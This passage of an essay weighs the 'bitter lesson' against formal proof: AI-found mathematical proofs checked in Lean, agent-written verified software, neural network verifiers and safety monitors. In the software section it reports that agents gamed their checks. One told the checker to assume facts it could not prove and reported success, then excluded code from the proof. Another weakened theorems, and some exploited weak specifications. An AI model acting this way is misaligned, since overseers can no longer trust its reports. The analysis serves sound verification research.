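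At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) describes the approach as a hybrid of a language model and classic search. A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of six problems without tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and an OpenAI researcher said it had received very little training specific to the contest. A more general system did better without the formal language, which is the bitter lesson's pattern on a short timescale. But with no formal proofs for Lean to check, former medallists had to grade the answers.

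### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure (in units that set the density to 1), ν the viscosity and f any outside force. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth force.

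OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running an internal model found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of work by one agent. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars".

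OpenAI's staff mostly managed the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that blowup is impossible and others to prove that it happens. They also set an easier version of the problem using the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler version with no outside force in the equations, which took about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to the harder one and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

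People outside OpenAI may have contributed too. The effort began after a rumour that two such problems had been solved. The rumour was related to unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see that work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

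In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force. A scaling property of the equations suggests how this could happen. If u(x, t) is a solution with f = 0, so is

λu(λx, λ²t)

for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the second flow has half the size and twice the speed, and everything in it takes a quarter of the time. Imagine a swirl that turns into a half-sized copy of itself after one second, then a quarter-sized copy, and so on. All the cycles together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed has doubled infinitely often.

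The difficulty is to show that such a flow exists. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says the proof starts from an approximate self-repeating solution that a computer builds numerically. Like a passed test, this approximation alone would not prove that an exact solution exists. Rigorous perturbation theory then turns it into an exact one. Tao says the work used AI heavily and followed a strategy that experts had already thought might work. This proof also has a Lean version, though Tao says the written paper still needs work before it is a proper exposition.

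### A strange sphere and a faster algorithm

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the basic topological form of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the standard four-dimensional sphere. A counterexample, called an exotic sphere, can be stretched into the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026), John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. The four-dimensional case stayed open until December 4, 2026, when OpenAI published six papers by an internal model.

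The main paper, 177 pages long, relies on an invariant called Khovanov homology, which must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. The model constructed spaces that are continuously equivalent to the standard sphere, then showed that their Khovanov homology differs from the sphere's. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu told Nature that the proof contains new ideas and partly builds on his own work.

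IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that a Lean proof establishes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, but by a different route from the main paper's. The Lean proof doesn't cover everything else in the six papers, such as the result that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, so readers still have to follow the written arguments for those parts.

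The fourth result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) gives a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best earlier method without random choices took longer by a factor of α(n), the inverse of the Ackermann function. That factor grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could store. Timing experiments therefore could not tell the two growth rates apart, so the difference has to be proved.

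In a statement that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Expert readers checked this result, whereas Lean checked the other three.

### The theorem and the paper

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

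Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof. To bound the first m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

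These mismatches don't put the theorem in doubt, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, only some with Lean proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of them.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, avoids the mismatch because there is no paper to match. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one could read it all, yet the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it within a day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their statement,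 which sets out four checks:

- Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Comparator, one of the comparison tools, was still in beta testing at best when Rute (2025) discussed it on a forum for Lean users in December 2025. Such tools need a file that states the theorem without the proof. Rute warned that this statement can be wrong, so the first check needed people who know number theory.

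Progress is much slower when people have to check the proofs. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

### Can a search fool the checker?

A prover that trains on whatever proofs the checker accepts will tend to exploit any bug that makes a proof easier, so a bug that ordinary users would never meet could regularly produce false theorems. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason for caution, because their separately written programs shared far more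 failures than chance would predict.

Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, have a better safeguard. Each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Such a soundness proof is feasible because a checker only has to apply a short list of rules, even when the proof it checks is 17 million lines long.

### Does the checker count against the bitter lesson?

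The bitter lesson held for finding proofs. General-purpose models overtook a system built for formal mathematics, and more compute, spread over thousands of agents, led to solutions to problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Built-in knowledge of fluids or topology doesn't seem to have been necessary. The models drew on centuries of human mathematics, and Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern number theory. But they learned that mathematics from text, so they still count as general methods.

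People specified all of the kernel's behaviour. It learns nothing, and a larger model hasn't replaced it. The formula for invalid proofs shows why replacing it is hard. If one attempt in a million is valid, and 99% of accepted proofs must be valid, a learned checker could wrongly accept only about one invalid proof in 100 million. Starting from an error rate of 1%, that requires a millionfold reduction. If the error rate fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.3, the reduction would take 10²⁰ times as much compute, even before allowing for a prover that learns to exploit the checker's mistakes.

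However, the requirement loosens as provers improve. If half of all attempts are valid and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, 99% of the accepted proofs are valid. Mathematicians relied for centuries on human referees, who also make mistakes. A learned checker that reads ordinary prose could therefore take over much routine refereeing, while Lean remains most useful for long searches in which valid proofs are extremely rare.

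If one compares the kernel with the rules of chess in AlphaZero, it is not an exception to the bitter lesson. People wrote both by hand, and nobody regards the chess rules as a defeat for learning. Sutton argues against building in knowledge of how to solve a problem, and the kernel contains no advice on how to prove anything about primes, just as the rules of chess contain no advice on how to play.

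The comparison with chess isn't perfect. Chess came with complete rules, whereas mathematicians worked for most of their history without formal ones, and people built Lean to be more reliable than a human reader. In that sense an engineered method competed with general ones at checking proofs, and it is still ahead. But a learned judge, however accurate, would do a slightly different job. Its approval would be strong evidence that a valid proof exists, while Lean's kernel checks the proof itself. The kernel is therefore better seen as part of the problem to be solved, like the rules of chess, than as an exception to the bitter lesson.

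It is harder to say the same of Mathlib. Its definitions contain a lot of human mathematical knowledge, and the Riemann proof depends on them directly. A model could write its own definitions, but someone would still have to confirm that its "prime number" means what mathematicians mean by it, which a proof checker cannot do.

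## Software that must be proved correct

A proof can cover every input a program will ever receive, which testing can't do because even a list of ten 32-bit numbers can take about 10⁹⁶ different values. But the proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Mathematicians usually have the statement before they look for a proof, whereas for most software somebody has to write it first.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

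A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Here is one for a program that receives a list of numbers, *in*, and should return the same numbers in order, as a list *out*:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

This looks reasonable, since no number may be smaller than one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that this useless program is correct. The specification needs a second line:

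for every value v, count(v, out) = count(v, in)

For the input [3, 1, 2], the empty list now fails, because the number 1 appears once in the input and never in the output. Only [1, 2, 3] meets both requirements.

A sorting program can take the numbers one at a time and put each in front of the first number in the output that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. A short proof shows that the output is always in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. Both properties hold at the start, when the output is empty and no numbers have been taken. Each step preserves them, because the new number goes where it keeps the order and nothing else changes. So both properties hold for lists of any length.

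Even the corrected specification leaves out speed. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one would meet the specification, but at a billion orderings a second it could take 77 years to sort 20 numbers. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want.

### What people proved by hand

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory and decides which other programs may run. (It has nothing to do with the proof-checking kernel in Lean.) According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, new tools and verification together took about 25 person-years.

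The original proof shows that the C code does only what a more abstract specification allows. It left out the assembly and boot code, and it assumed that the compiler and hardware work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the machine code matches the C and that the kernel enforces its access rules. Early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144.

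CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. Its main theorem is that the translated program behaves only as the original allows. *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports that CompCert had reached about 100,000 lines of program and proof and six person-years of work by 2018. Both program and proof are written in Coq, now called Rocq, which checks proofs much as Lean does.

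Yang, Chen and colleagues compared CompCert with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and looked for a compiler whose answer differed from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, both widely used. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

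Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too, but none in the stages that improve a program's speed, where all the other compilers had bugs. Six wrong translations came from a part of the compiler that nobody had verified. Two other bugs produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't go below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the chip had left out this limit, so the proof, though valid, didn't rule out the instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected it. After CompCert's developer extended the verified part, tests using six years of processor time found no wrong translations in the early 2011 version, and no other compiler in the study did as well.

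A majority vote among compilers would miss a mistake that most of them share, and the separately written missile programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had many mistakes in common. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Their study therefore supplies some evidence on how often "proved" software fails, which Littlewood and Strigini had found missing. In CompCert, the failures came from unproved code and a faulty description of the hardware.

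### Models that write the program and the proof

Verified software has stayed rare because the proofs take so much work, much of which language models now do. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. The models mostly had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

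| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus, which works with Rust programs, pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older benchmark, where models only add the proof to an existing Dafny program, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

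The models couldn't change the specifications, but many of those were faulty. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the solved tasks and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated from another language. So roughly a quarter of these valid proofs proved something other than what people had intended. Where a specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one, like the sorting program that returns nothing.

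Most of those tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 collections of code with several interdependent parts, based on real software and rewritten in Lean. Each agent had 90 minutes to write the missing programs and prove all the specifications, which averaged 63 per collection. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 collections. It proved 87% of all specifications, but those it missed were mostly the hardest, and even one unproved specification can leave a bug undetected.

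GPT-5.5 completed the 27 at a very high reasoning effort, which lets the model do more computation before it answers. At the default setting, it completed only two. This is strong support for the bitter lesson, because nobody added any knowledge of the programs between the two runs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also supports it, reporting that general coding agents can replace the specialised systems that researchers had built around models for writing proofs, with better results.

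### Whole programs

In 2026 people also used agents to verify complete programs. The one most like seL4 is xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verified its 6,657 lines with 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote much of the proof. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and took 102 days, which is under seven person-months even if both researchers worked every day.

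The comparison with seL4's 25 person-years isn't quite fair, because the seL4 team also designed a kernel and had to invent many of its methods, whereas xv6 already existed. But xv6's designers hadn't written it with proof in mind, and the xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, down to individual machine instructions.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for a simple language similar to Fortran. Claude Code wrote much of it under Rinard's supervision. The work took 34 days and produced 38,188 lines of Lean, about 31,000 of them theorems and proofs. Claude Code also wrote the formal definition of the language, in roughly 200 lines. Rinard scanned the definition and found it broadly plausible, but didn't audit it rigorously.

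*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software. Agents wrote nearly all of it, including the specifications. For most of this code, the proofs only rule out errors such as reading past the end of a list, but a few of the simpler components are proved to compute the right result. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one component, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a few agents for five weeks. Their work ranged from application code down to a processor design sent for manufacture, and no person reviewed the proofs.

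| Project | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 and CompCert | People | People | People |
| Vericoding benchmark | People, with some translation by models | Models | Models |
| Vero | People and models, with human review | Models | Models |
| xv6 | Mostly people | People | Mostly models |
| Security software | Models, with human review | Mostly models | Models |
| Axon | Model, with a quick human check | Model | Model |

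### How a proved program can still be wrong

The xv6 project has a problem similar to that of the empty list. Its main theorem implies that if someone types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A machine that never prints anything also satisfies this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge the limitation and note that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print. Rinard faced the same problem in Axon, since a compiler that rejects every program never produces a wrong translation. A separate theorem rules this out by guaranteeing a translation for every well-formed program.

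In five cases, the agents in Vero took advantage of specifications that didn't cover speed. They replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same requirements. This let them prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithm. Whether the replacement is acceptable depends on how fast the program has to be.

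A specification can also be wrong about the hardware. Axon's model of its chip rounds twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, but the real chip rounds once, so the compiled program's results can differ slightly from those in the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal description of the processor that xv6 runs on.

Some requirements never get into the specification. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. The software put two values in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the order. The error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the program had only connected to copies of itself, both sides would have made the same mistake and the connection would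 have worked.

Agents may also weaken the statements they have to prove. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some required facts, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Rinard's agent sometimes added assumptions to a difficult theorem or weakened its conclusion. The remedy is to set the statement in advance and keep the agent from editing it, as both benchmarks do.

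More compute can help find bad specifications too. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But the method catches only impossible requirements, so it would miss the faulty sorting specification, which is far too easy to meet. To catch such errors, developers could have agents search for absurd programs that a specification allows, although a person or another model would still have to recognise them as absurd.

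### Who built the knowledge?

The finished Axon compiler consists of explicit rules that a person can read, like the engineered software of earlier decades. It contains no neural network, but a learned system wrote its rules. This supports the bitter lesson if the lesson is that people shouldn't hand-build knowledge of how to solve a problem, but not if it is that the finished product should be a network.

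Sutton's essay supports the claim about hand-building. Sutton writes that agents should find good approximations to the world, but "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". The essay doesn't restrict what form these approximations take, and its first example, Deep Blue, won through search without a neural network. A program that a model discovers and proves correct therefore fits the lesson well.

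Compilers and sorting programs have exact tasks that fit in a short specification, so one can't object that a readable program would have to capture a world that Sutton considers endlessly complex. An explicit program for such a task also has the advantage that people can prove it correct for every input. As in mathematics, even a model that usually fails can then produce a program suitable for use where errors are intolerable, provided the checker is sound and the specification covers every dangerous failure.

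It is harder to say how much of the knowledge came from the models. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked out the overall approach to verifying xv6 and wrote prompts that add up to about three times the length of their paper. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove one stage of a compiler correct. Its template was a proof of a similar stage that had taken human experts several months. Rinard gave Claude Code a reference to an earlier paper on the technique it was to use, and thinks the model's training data almost certainly included verified compilers built by hand.

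Knowledge that a model gets from its training data counts as learned, but a template or a detailed plan from the supervisor is human knowledge of how to solve the problem. Philipp's project relied less on this human knowledge, since the supervisor gave only high-level hints and wrote no code or proof steps. None of these projects measured how much worse the agents would have done without the help. The Vero results are clearer evidence for general methods, because people supplied the goals and the agents had to find the programs and proofs themselves.

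The evidence increasingly favours general methods for producing verified software. But an engineer choosing what to install in an aircraft may reasonably prefer an explicit, proved program to a neural network, whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

In both cases people still have to decide what the program should do. This is consistent with the bitter lesson, as was giving AlphaZero the rules of chess. Models can already draft specifications, and some mistakes in them are easy to check for. For example, another model could check the order of the SSH values against a public standard. But for a new program, there may be no written record of what its users want, and a model has to get that information from them.

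Some goals are also very hard to state formally. Philipp points out that no proof can establish whether an interface feels smooth or looks acceptable. Recognising a pedestrian is another such goal, and there the product probably does have to be a network, so any proof has to be about the network itself.

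## Proving properties of trained networks

When Claude Code writes a compiler and proves it correct, the proof is about the compiler's explicit rules and does not depend on Claude. A proof about a network has to cover the formula the network computes, with all its parameters.

A network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have. It searches for a proof that the property holds for every allowed input, or for a counterexample. This works well for small networks but not yet for the largest ones.

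### Bounds on a two-neuron network

In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with one input x, two such neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. No test can try every x, but a verifier can pass the whole range through the network at once. It finds that h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are valid but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

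The property still holds, because y is the absolute value of x and can't exceed 1. The bound of 2 comes from letting both neurons output 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

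Another remedy is to keep each bound as a function of x. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN that does this by bounding ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (t + 1)/2, so the output y is at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel, giving an upper bound of exactly 1 without the verifier splitting anything.

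### Why deep networks are harder

Interval bounds get looser with each layer. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are each between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes their sum and their difference, which are both between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results to get 2x₁, so the true range is still −2 to 2. Interval bounds are calculated as if the sum and the difference were unrelated, so they give −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. If 20 layers in a row took sums and differences like this, the bounds would be 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

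The effect is just as strong in real networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split large networks across two GPUs to fit them into memory, which required using interval bounds for some intermediate layers. The final bounds differed from those of CROWN on a single GPU by about 2.5 to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

Splitting into cases gives an exact answer, but each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, one can write any logic puzzle of a certain kind as a ReLU network, so a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

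If a verifier had to go through all the cases, doubling its compute would let it handle one more neuron. At the recent rate Epoch AI gives, one doubling every 1.7 years, a verifier with a fixed budget could handle about six more neurons each decade. Good verifiers do far better on most networks, because they split the problem into cases only when their bounds are too loose. But nobody can tell from a network's size how long a proof will take.

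### A table that became a network

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It tells an aircraft either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn gently or sharply to the left or right. Its designers described an encounter with seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. They then scored each of the five pieces of advice in 120 million situations.

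The resulting table took up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had shrunk it 180-fold. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, where about 120 megabytes would be acceptable. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores.

Training with ordinary squared error worked badly because the best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. The network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. A loss that penalized errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on only one. Julian and colleagues explain that the network smooths out jumps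 between the table's entries.

A computer can check every entry in a table, but it can't check a network's inputs one by one because they span a continuous range. Katz and colleagues studied a version of the collision-avoidance system made of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so one network could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases to check. Their verifier, Reluplex, delayed splitting neurons into these two cases for as long as possible and proved several useful properties. For example, it proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

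Some of these proofs originally took days, and some never finished. The same networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 queries about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

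Proving a property of each piece of advice may not show that a whole flight is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) covers complete encounters, in which the aircraft move and the networks keep giving new advice. It works backwards from unsafe situations and finds that the compressed prototype can lead to them. The earlier proofs were valid, but the properties they proved were not enough to guarantee a safe flight.

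### How large a network can be

The 2026 contest had 13 entrants and 3,373 queries in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them with fast bounds computed on a GPU and splitting where necessary. Its results on five groups of networks give a sense of the range:

| Networks | Parameters each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate valid in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
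| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice over a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

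How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but their operations are harder to bound, and the contest excluded the easiest queries about them.

The proven properties also get weaker as the networks get larger. A proof about a controller covers every state the system could be in, within set limits. A proof about an image classifier covers only images almost identical to one particular photograph, so eighteen such proofs don't rule out mistakes on other photographs.

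Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the contest's transformers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, because the verifiers don't yet scale to a whole model. They wanted to know how closely the simpler networks people use to interpret a layer match the layer itself.

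They also found a more basic obstacle. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and even a fast verifier can't prove that a model is robust when it isn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, likewise says that current models and methods don't allow strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

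### Can people trust the verifier?

Several programs in the contest gave wrong or unsupported answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even the winner gave one. The organisers know a claimed proof is wrong if another program finds a valid counterexample, but a false proof can go unnoticed if none does. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about transformers, while the winner reported 123. But ACT lost points for bad answers elsewhere, and the transformer queries contain too few false properties to expose a faulty verifier.

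Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a network whose output is verified to stay just within a limit may cross it when run. Ladner and colleagues keep the software that runs the networks the same, which makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't remove the rounding error.

These verifiers offer less certainty than Lean because contest entrants mostly report only a verdict. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

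The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. As with verified compilers, a general method produced an engineered tool that nearly beat the best specialists.

### What aviation asks for

Aviation regulators want more from a learned component than a good average score. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a learned component is fit for its purpose. Collins cites the report when describing a test it contributed to VNN-COMP. According to Collins, learned components in safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to be approved. Checking that a trained model is correct and robust is crucial because it helps show that the model has no unintended functions.

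The test covers networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when sensor readings change slightly. Others require it to move in a consistent direction as readings shift, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17. Such checks can catch absurd behaviour, but a network could pass them all and still be wrong about how long a part will last.

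### What provable robustness costs

Developers can train a network to make its properties easier to prove. The contest's organisers report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. "Proved accuracy" here is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no allowed change to the pixels would alter the answer.

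| Largest change to a pixel value (scale of 0–255) | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks have exceeded 95% accuracy on these photographs for years, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. Making the wider network robust to changes four times as large lowered its ordinary accuracy by another 28 percentage points. Few people would accept that loss in a car's vision system, where the added mistakes on normal images could do more harm than the guarantee prevents.

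Verification can also hinder scaling. In the first two rows, the wider network was more accurate but had lower proved accuracy. If every query that timed out had been provable, the wider network would have had the higher proved accuracy too, at 74.6% compared with 72.6%. A developer who can only use what a verifier can prove may therefore have to choose the smaller, less accurate network.

But making a network verifiable doesn't always reduce its performance so much. The ACAS Xu networks outperformed the table they replaced and were small enough to verify. They had only a handful of inputs and an exact target to match, whereas a photograph has thousands of inputs and no formula specifies what it shows.

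### A verified monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the network if they put a simple monitor between it and the machine. The usual design works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of the machine to check whether a backup controller could still keep it safe after that action.
3. If so, the machine takes the action. If not, the backup controller takes over.

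The proof resembles the one for the sorting program. At the start, the backup can keep the machine safe. The monitor blocks any action that would leave the backup unable to do so, so the backup can always keep the machine safe, however badly the network behaves. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the model of the machine, all of which can be small.

The cost in performance comes from the monitor's caution. Suppose a vehicle can see 25 metres ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance, d. Without the reaction time, the earlier formula for stopping distance gives a highest safe speed of

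v = √(2bd)

On a dry road the braking deceleration b might be 8 m/s², which allows a speed of 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. If the monitor can't detect whether the road is wet, it must use a lower value, such as 4 m/s², and the limit falls to about 14 m/s, or 32 mph. The vehicle then drives 29% slower than necessary on every dry road, even if its learned controller would have handled the road perfectly.

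A sensor that reliably detects a wet road would restore full speed on dry days, but engineers would then have to verify the sensor too. If it relies on a network to judge the road surface, they would again have to verify a trained network.

### Should advanced AI consist of provable parts?

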